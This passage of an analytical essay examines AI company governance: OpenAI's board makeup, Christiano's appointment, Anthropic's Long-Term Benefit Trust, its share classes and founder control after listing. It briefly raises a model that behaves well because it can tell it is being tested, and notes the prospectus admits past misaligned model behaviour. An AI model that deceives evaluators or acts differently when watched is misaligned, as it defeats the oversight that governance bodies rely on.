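| Technology business | 4: Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley | 4: Altman, D'Angelo, Fidji Simo, Bret Taylor | 3: Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor |
| Finance | 0 | 0 | 3: Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez, Robin Vince |
| Government | 0 | 1: Larry Summers | 1: Paul Nakasone |
| Philanthropy | 0 | 1: Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 1: Desmond-Hellmann |
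| Science | 1: Sutskever | 0 | 1: Zico Kolter (Foundation only) |
| AI safety | 1: Toner | 0 | 1: Paul Christiano (Foundation only) |
| Law and other business | 0 | 1: Nicole Seligman | 1: Seligman |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 11, of whom 9 also sit on the company's board |

Several people could go in more than one row. Desmond-Hellmann ran the Gates Foundation but is also an oncologist who led the development of cancer drugs, as Inside Philanthropy notes. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied how to make AI models harder to attack, so he might count as a second safety specialist. Moving either would not alter the largest change, the increase in people from finance from no seats to a third of the company's board.

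A director's career is a poor guide to how they will vote. In November 2023 the technology executives on OpenAI's board split, with D'Angelo and McCauley voting to dismiss Altman and Brockman quitting in protest. Sutskever, the scientist, voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter demanding its reversal. Counts of directors' careers show what experience a board can draw on, but not whether it would stop a release.

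The financiers joined too late to have caused OpenAI to give up its cap on returns. OpenAI (2025) announced the appointment of Ogunlesi, who runs an infrastructure investment firm, on January 14, 2025, more than two weeks after it had published its plan for ordinary shares. Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, the chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, nine months after the restructuring. According to the OpenAI Foundation, both had worked at Goldman Sachs, Vince for 26 years, which is the sort of shared career DiMaggio and Powell had in mind. But Quartz (2026) noted that OpenAI was moving toward a possible stock market listing, for which it had filed confidentially the month before. The company's plans probably influenced its choice of directors more than the reverse.

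OpenAI's March 2024 board is a more plausible case of influence by professional norms. Most of its members came from conventional organizations, and nine months later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. However, investors had demanded the same change in October 2024, and Altman stood to gain from it, so the timing is no better evidence for professional norms than for money or self-interest. The directors also did not hold out for a conventional structure, and agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge when two attorneys general objected in 2025.

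The change of directors began with coercion, since employees and investors had demanded a different board. Almost any organization would then have looked for experienced directors, because Sutskever had blamed the crisis partly on inexperienced ones. Doing so may be a shared professional norm, but it was also a sensible response.

### A safety researcher joins the Foundation

Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board in September 2026 went against the trend. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

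Christiano's views are unusual for a corporate director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they can verify.

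Delaware's late October 2026 deadline for a second Foundation-only director partly explains the timing of the appointment, but a retired executive would have met that condition just as well as a safety researcher. The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and in this case it chose someone who fits that description.

Both of the AI researchers who oversee OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano, sit on the committee that can halt a release, which is where their knowledge is most useful. But neither can vote on the company's budget, computing contracts or choice of chief executive, which affect safety long before a model is ready. Christiano's appointment also limits his work for the government. He remains a technical adviser to its AI testing center but has recused himself from all model evaluations there and from anything involving OpenAI.

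### Anthropic's trustees

Christiano had also been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), in 2023. The others were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND research institute and had held senior posts in US intelligence and the White House, and the leaders of three charitable organizations. Neil Buddy Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the five who is still a trustee.

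*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of October 21, 2026, with the fifth seat empty. Shah chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine leads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and earlier worked on foreign policy in government. Ben Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

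The table also includes every director the trust is known or thought to have chosen for Anthropic's board.

| Main background | Trustees in 2023 | Trustees in October 2026 | Directors chosen by the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1: Christiano | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 1: Matheny | 2: Bernanke, Fontaine | 0 |
| Philanthropy | 3: Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson, Shah | 1: Shah | 0 |
| Science | 0 | 1: Stubbs | 0 |
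| Technology business | 0 | 0 | 2: Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps (left in May 2026) |
| Finance | 0 | 0 | 1: Chris Liddell (probably) |
| Other business | 0 | 0 | 1: Vas Narasimhan |
| Total | 5 | 4, with one vacancy | 4 |

Anthropic's prospectus still lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees cover the last three fields well. Stubbs comes closest to having expertise in AI safety. He uses AI in his research every day and has written about keeping AI-assisted science reproducible, but that is a different subject from keeping a powerful model under control.

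Conflicts of interest may also explain the loss of safety expertise. Christiano left in 2024 to join the government's new AI safety institute, and Matheny had left a few months earlier to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Few people know AI safety well, and most of them work for an AI company, test its models, advise its regulators or depend on its donors. A trust that insists on independence will have trouble keeping these experts, while distinguished economists with no ties to the industry are much easier to find.

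The trust's choice of directors fits the normative explanation better. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Kreps co-founded the software company Confluent, and Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors before serving in the first Trump White House. Anthropic describes Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a physician-scientist who has overseen the approval of more than 35 new medicines. Shareholders might well have picked the same people, even though the trust was created to be different from shareholders.

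Some of these choices also had practical reasons. Nasdaq, where Anthropic planned to list, requires a company's audit committee to include someone with financial experience, which Liddell has. Narasimhan comes from an industry that must test its products before release and abandon those that fail, so his experience is more relevant to AI safety than his job title suggests.

Outsiders have had trouble determining which directors the trust chose. Anthropic said in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the seven-member board, but when it announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say who had made it. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, infers by elimination that the trust appointed Liddell. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as a trust appointee.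 The other directors are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Yasmin Razavi, an investor.

The trust soon lost its majority. Kreps stepped down in May, and on October 7 the trust had still not replaced him. If loops is right about Liddell, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trustees' slowness gave Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the deciding vote in any tie for at least four months.

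### Expertise or standing

Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kingston makes a similar criticism in more detail, arguing that the trustees may understand foreign policy and economic disruption well but seem to have less expertise in the loss of human control over AI. He adds that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Bernanke is evidently willing to take the danger seriously, but that does not equip him to judge whether a safeguard works.

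Suppose Anthropic tells the trustees that a new model is safe to release because it never deceived anyone in testing. A specialist would ask whether the model could tell it was being tested. Someone from another field may not know to ask, and would have to rely on the staff whose work the trust is supposed to check.

A good reply to this criticism is that people with long and successful careers elsewhere don't need Anthropic's approval. If Bernanke resigned in protest, newspapers and investors would want to know why, whereas they might dismiss a little-known researcher as an alarmist. Anthropic has only hinted at this reply. Anthropic (2026) says that trustees are chosen for expertise "across a wide range of areas", and Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field".

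OpenAI's experience supports the reply. Its 2023 board included a specialist in AI policy and safety and one of the world's leading AI researchers. It still failed to foresee how employees would react, to explain its decision, or to hold its position for a week. The directors lacked experience running a large organization in a crisis and did not have enough standing with staff and investors to survive one.

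But standing only helps once the trustees have noticed a problem. Their right to request an outside review can make up for some missing expertise, provided they know when to use it. The critics are therefore right about the trust's membership, even if experienced outsiders are worth having. The trust has five seats, enough for both outsiders and safety researchers, and it could fill the vacancy with a safety researcher without losing any of its present members' influence. In 2026, OpenAI recruited a safety researcher who had previously left Anthropic's trust.

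### How the trustees work

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Anthropic says they do so "in consultation with" the company. They also advise its leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. According to loops, Anthropic must tell them before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

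Much of this was hard to check before the listing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (October 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. Loops noted that a separate voting agreement, also unpublished at the time, might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

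The trustees' clearest influence has been on the board's membership. Anthropic's board consulted them before it weakened the company's safety policy in February 2026, but neither the board nor the trustees have disclosed that advice. No public evidence shows that the trustees changed a decision about a model, a contract or a release. They may have done so privately, and advice that persuaded management before a decision would leave no public record.

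Their independence also depends on who chose them and what they do next. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent. Stubbs had helped Harvard get access to AI models including Claude, and left his post as an AI adviser there only weeks before he joined the trust, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). This tie to Anthropic was fairly weak and gave him no stake in the company.

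More troubling is the move by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, who left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with management, and senior jobs there normally come with company stock, which trustees may not own. There is no evidence that Cuéllar went easy on the company in the hope of a job. Many governments make departing officials wait a year or two before working for companies they used to oversee, and the trust could adopt the same rule.

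## Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic's trustees influence the company mainly by choosing its directors. They gained that right in stages after 2023 and kept it when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. The listing also gave the seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic may therefore have avoided control by ordinary shareholders by adopting founder control, which is also common among technology companies.

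### The design of 2023

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to give directors a reason to balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions would affect people far outside the company. After a funding round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors.

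Most private trusts have named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust instead serves the same purpose as the company, to benefit humanity, so it has no named beneficiary who could sue. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. But the trust exists to restrain these parties, and they may prefer it to be passive. The OpenAI Foundation, as a charity, also answers to two attorneys general.

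Anthropic gave the trust control of the board in stages. The trust could elect one of five directors at first, and three as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic promised it this majority within four years. The company regarded the trust as an experiment and wanted to learn how it worked before the stakes grew. The same amendment gave investors the right to elect a director.

The last stage, which let the trust elect a majority of the board, came in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. The trustees had chosen Jay Kreps in May 2024 and added Reed Hastings in May 2025, but their appointees did not become a majority until April 2026, about 17 months after the trust gained that right. Reading only the charter in 2025 would have suggested that the trust controlled the board, when founders and investors had chosen most of its members.

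### Who can overrule the trustees

The trustees elect their own successors, so Anthropic wanted a way to correct the trust if it went wrong. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust's influence over the board grew.

Accounts of these rules differ, mostly because Anthropic has rewritten them. The table's first two rows come from Longterm Wiki's summaries of the company's earlier charter, the third from loops, and the last from Mowshowitz.

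| Period | How others could change the trust's powers or overrule it |
|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | Holders of 75% of the voting power, or majorities of the founders' stock and of the investors' preferred stock |
| From November 2025 | Holders of 85% of the voting power, or a route that required 75% of the founders' voting common stock |
| Charter of September 2026 | The charter contained no override. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent and a supermajority of several classes |
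| Since the listing | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

Before the listing, critics worried that Amazon and Google could help form the necessary supermajority, or that an activist investor could buy enough stock to abolish the trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell at a higher price. The old rules made both unlikely. Non-voting preferred stock did not count toward the total, and under the 85% rule anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes could block the change. The route through the founders' stock was a bigger weakness, because it gave an important role to the people the trust oversees.

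Loops suspected that the override had moved from the charter into the trust agreement, which was still private in early October 2026. Rijo reports that Anthropic published the trust agreement later that month as an exhibit to its stock market filing, along with the agreement among the founders. Outsiders had waited three years to see the trust's rules.

Outside investors cannot currently remove the trust by themselves. Anthropic's founders, who run the company, and the staff who work for them hold the check on the trustees. The staff's role probably depends on Class E stock, which Anthropic issues only to employees other than the co-founders and which carries votes on a few specified matters. According to Rijo, employees lose this stock if they go to work for a rival.

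If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Anthropic's employees could join the founders in voting to overrule the trust, without risking their jobs or their stock. At OpenAI in 2023, employees had to threaten to resign before the board would take Sam Altman back. Knowing they could be overruled, the trustees might not act unless they expected the staff to support them.

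The arrangement also protects the trust, because the founders need the employees' agreement to dismantle it. Many employees joined a company that advertised its concern for safety, and they might refuse to help remove its main safeguard. But they also own a great deal of stock. If the founders said that the trustees were about to destroy the company's value, employees would have to choose between the trust and most of their wealth.

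### What Anthropic sold

On November 17, 2026, Anthropic was planning to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would sell 980 million at $83. This made the offering worth $81.3 billion, a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks managing the sale then bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing stockholders who sold some of their shares received the rest. Anthropic's private sale to chip and cloud companies raised another $26 billion.

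*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate of roughly $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's value at the offer price. At $83 a share, that implies about 18 billion shares, of which buyers in the offering got a little over 6%.

Anthropic's stock comes in five classes. Two of them, F and T, consist of a single share each.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
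| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share, but together never more than 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
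| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

General votes are those on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

Anthropic also gave its own Public Benefit Fund about 847 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts this at about 5% of the company, which fits the share count better than Vonk's figure of 6.5%. The fund has no votes. The trust has votes but no financial stake, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it would lose nothing if holding back a model reduced the company's value.

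### Counting the votes

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, a bare majority. The founders normally decide who fills the other three seats through their Class F share, which carries 50.1% of any general vote, enough to outvote all other stockholders combined.

A pension fund that owned 10% of all Class A stock would have about 5% of general votes, because Class A stock carries 49.9% of them in total. Issuing more Class A stock would reduce the fund's share of the vote but not the founders' 50.1%. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that buyers of Class A stock generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

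The seven founders also own about 240 million shares each of ordinary Class A stock, almost 1.7 billion in total, or roughly 9% of the company. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their equity. If all seven did so, they would own less than 2% of Anthropic and still control most stockholder votes. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away up to 98% and keep a say in how the Class F share votes.

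The best public-spirited argument for the founders' share is that, with ordinary stock, founders who gave their wealth to charity would also give away their votes, and so would have a reason to keep the money. But Anthropic has another way to deal with that problem. According to Rijo, two charities that own its stock have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei. He alone holds those votes, whereas he shares the Class F vote with six others.

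If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A stockholders. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one will not decide, while Class A stockholders favor it by 70% to 30%. The Class F votes then divide 70 to 30, and the proposal passes. Public stockholders therefore have real influence when the founders are divided, which gives the founders a reason to settle their disagreements privately.

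The founders' power and the trust's apply to different decisions, and some decisions require both, so *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding them as if they were percentages of the same vote. Under Delaware law, the sale of a whole company normally requires the approval of its board and then of its stockholders. A buyer for Anthropic would therefore need the support of the founders and at least one director elected by the trust. The board can dismiss the chief executive without asking stockholders, so the four directors whom the trust elects could remove Amodei over the objections of the other three. This is the trust's most important power, though the founders and employees could later overrule it.

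Outside investors lost the most, going from choosing one director to choosing none. Before the listing, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to the board, and preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi. The founders' share now controls all three seats. Founders and early backers usually have to share power with the public when a company lists its shares. Anthropic's board instead became less conventional when financial pressure should have made it more so.

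Anthropic could probably insist on this because investors badly wanted the stock and the company had enough cash to postpone the sale. A company that needed the money within months would have been in a weaker position, as OpenAI was when it accepted its investors' deadlines.

Because of the trust's power over the board, Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic listed, treats the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including one that requires an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on its nominating committee. The trust exists to make the board independent of management, but here it has helped the company give a manager a role in choosing directors. OpenAI is stricter on this point because two states required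 its nominating committee to consist entirely of independent directors.

### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share expires if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds it, so five would have to leave first. The founders are fairly young and very committed to Anthropic, and Vonk guesses that this could take five years or thirty.

Class A stockholders would then decide general votes and elect the three directors now chosen through the founders' share. According to KSL, Anthropic plans to divide its board at that point into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years, so that only two or three seats would come up for election at a time. Staggered boards like this were once a popular defense against hostile takeovers, but most major American companies have replaced them with annual elections, which make directors more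 responsive to stockholders.

The Class T share has no expiry date. Once the founders have left, the trustees will be the strongest single influence on the board, and Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic. Their knowledge of AI safety will then matter more than it does now, when they can rely on founders who have worked on the subject for years. Trustees who are distinguished generalists may be able to check the Amodeis without being nearly qualified to replace them.

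Anthropic also considered what would happen if the Class T stock passed to someone with no duty to its mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions alone would protect the mission much less than the trust does.

### Silicon Valley's own convention

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the new supervoting stock was meant to protect them from pressure from outside shareholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without it, their votes would have counted for little once the public could buy shares.

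The closest model is Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells heavily to governments. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* made the comparison before Anthropic's stockholders had approved the plan. When Palantir listed in 2020, it gave its three founders a special stock, also called Class F. Its votes adjust automatically so that the founders can control up to 49.999999% of the total as long as they keep a minimum holding. Anthropic gave its founders slightly more, enough to win a vote without support from any other stockholder.

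Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull. His control depends on shares that carry ten votes each, and he loses those votes if he sells or gives the shares away. Anthropic's founders can part with nearly all their shares and keep control, so their power depends less on ownership than his does. But Zuckerberg can act alone and choose Meta's entire board, whereas at least four of Anthropic's founders must agree, and even then they choose fewer than half of its directors.

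Companies with more than one class of stock used to be unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who tracks stock market listings. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, the figure was 48% (15 of 31).

Ritter also found that technology companies with two classes of stock did better after listing. Since 1980, they have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control makes companies successful, because investors have opposed such structures for years, and the founders who can impose them anyway tend to be those whose shares are in high demand.

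Given these figures, a founder who asks for extra votes is following a local custom. The custom's route to Anthropic also fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of how professions spread a model. Wilson Sonsini, the Silicon Valley law firm that represented Anthropic in its listing, had represented Palantir in 2020. A firm that has already drafted such a share, and seen regulators and investors accept it, can offer it to the next client at little risk. Nobody has shown that Anthropic took the idea from its lawyers, but with this precedent available, it would have had little need to invent the idea itself.

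Self-interest explains the founders' share at least as well as imitation does. The share gives votes to executives and brings investors nothing, as one would expect if leaders were protecting their own positions. Anthropic says the reason for it is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which may be true. But people who sincerely believe that their judgment is good for the world also have a reason to keep control, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell that motive from self-interest.

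The nearest precedent for Anthropic's trust is The New York Times Company, where holders of a special class of stock elect about 70% of the directors and ordinary stockholders elect the rest. A family trust holds nearly all of the special stock. The family wanted to protect the newspaper's independence, much as Anthropic wants to protect its mission. But the family also owns part of the business and profits from it, while Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to own stock in the company. Few large listed companies have let people with no financial interest choose most of the board. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, calls this arrangement an "experiment in corporate governance".

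Anthropic followed the technology industry in giving its founders a majority of general votes, but departed from it in letting the trust keep control of most board seats. The founders' majority may have made the trust easier to keep. They can tolerate a trust that elects four directors because no investor can use the remaining seats against them. Without that majority, they would have had to contend with both the trust and public stockholders.

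### Whether the trust is only for show

Critics who think the trust is powerless can point to the prospectus, where, Popular AI reports, Anthropic states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees choose directors, who supervise executives, who decide with their staff how to train and release Claude. The trustees can give advice, but nobody has to follow it.

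The trustees have been slow to appoint directors, have made conventional choices, and have had no known influence on a release. This gives the critics some support, because it is roughly what one would expect of a trust created only to reassure employees and regulators.

However, most of this is also true of ordinary stockholders. They do not run the companies they own, they usually vote once a year, and their influence comes from their ability to replace the directors. An investor who could elect four of a company's seven directors would still have power over it. The trust has that investor's main power, since it can both elect directors and remove the ones it elects. But it lacks the investor's motive to pay close attention. An owner of half a company watches it carefully because a mistake can cost billions, whereas the trustees have other jobs and lose no money if they miss something.

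Anthropic's main answer to its critics has been that the trust should develop with experience. In 2023 it defended the stockholders' power to overrule the trustees as a safeguard for an untested institution. In its 2026 filing it said it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This is a sensible reason to let someone correct the trust, but a weaker reason to give that power to the founders and employees, who would be most likely to use it in the kind of dispute the trustees are supposed to win.

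The listing is some evidence that the trust is more than symbolic. When Anthropic rewrote its charter and asked its stockholders to approve a new structure, the founders had a convenient opportunity to abolish the trust or let it expire. They kept it and published the agreement that governs it. But they gave up little by doing so. Buyers paid more than the expected price with the trust in place, and abolishing it would have embarrassed Anthropic, which had presented it for three years as proof of its intentions.

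The prospectus also warns that safety may cost stockholders money. In a letter to investors, the founders reserve the right to move more slowly than Anthropic could, even if competitors benefit. According to Vonk, their example is a model that Anthropic at first withheld from wide release because it was too capable at cyberattacks. The founders also promise to keep ads out of Claude, because ad revenue targets would push the company to make people use it more. The first risk the prospectus lists is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways, and may do so again.

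Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic used the same document to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. He notes that the company would join an industry-wide effort to slow the development of the most advanced models but would not slow down alone. He also says that its business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, which many safety researchers consider especially dangerous.

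Both readings are partly true, because a prospectus has to attract buyers, which explains the normal tone, and protect the company from lawsuits, which explains the warnings. Investors who knew that Anthropic might delay a product will find it harder to sue when it does. The warnings therefore make caution legally safer, but they do not commit anyone to it. Anthropic's decision to withhold a model is better evidence of caution, since the company gave up sales for a time. It shows that the executives were willing to be careful, but the trust matters most if they stop being willing.

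### The example of Ben & Jerry's

Disputes between a mission body and a company's owners are rare, but Ben & Jerry's has had several. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the American ice cream maker in 2000, it took control of finances and operations but agreed to an independent board to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies. The following year Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company, which continued to sell in those territories. The board sued Unilever, but the sale stood.

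Ben & Jerry's board had authority over the company's mission, while Unilever controlled the business. Deciding where to sell ice cream fell under both, and Unilever prevailed because it could sign the contracts. Any body whose authority is limited to a company's mission can lose a dispute over which decisions the mission covers.

OpenAI is more exposed to this problem than Anthropic, because its executives could argue that a decision falls outside the safety committee's authority. The directors that Anthropic's trust elects are a majority on every subject, from model releases to computing contracts, and no parent company can sell part of the business without them.

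But those directors use their own judgment once elected, since they are not the trust's employees, and they may decide that the executives are right rather than the trustees. The trustees could then replace them, but they would have to find four people willing to take over a $1.5 trillion company during a dispute with its founders, and persuade the company's employees not to vote with the other side.
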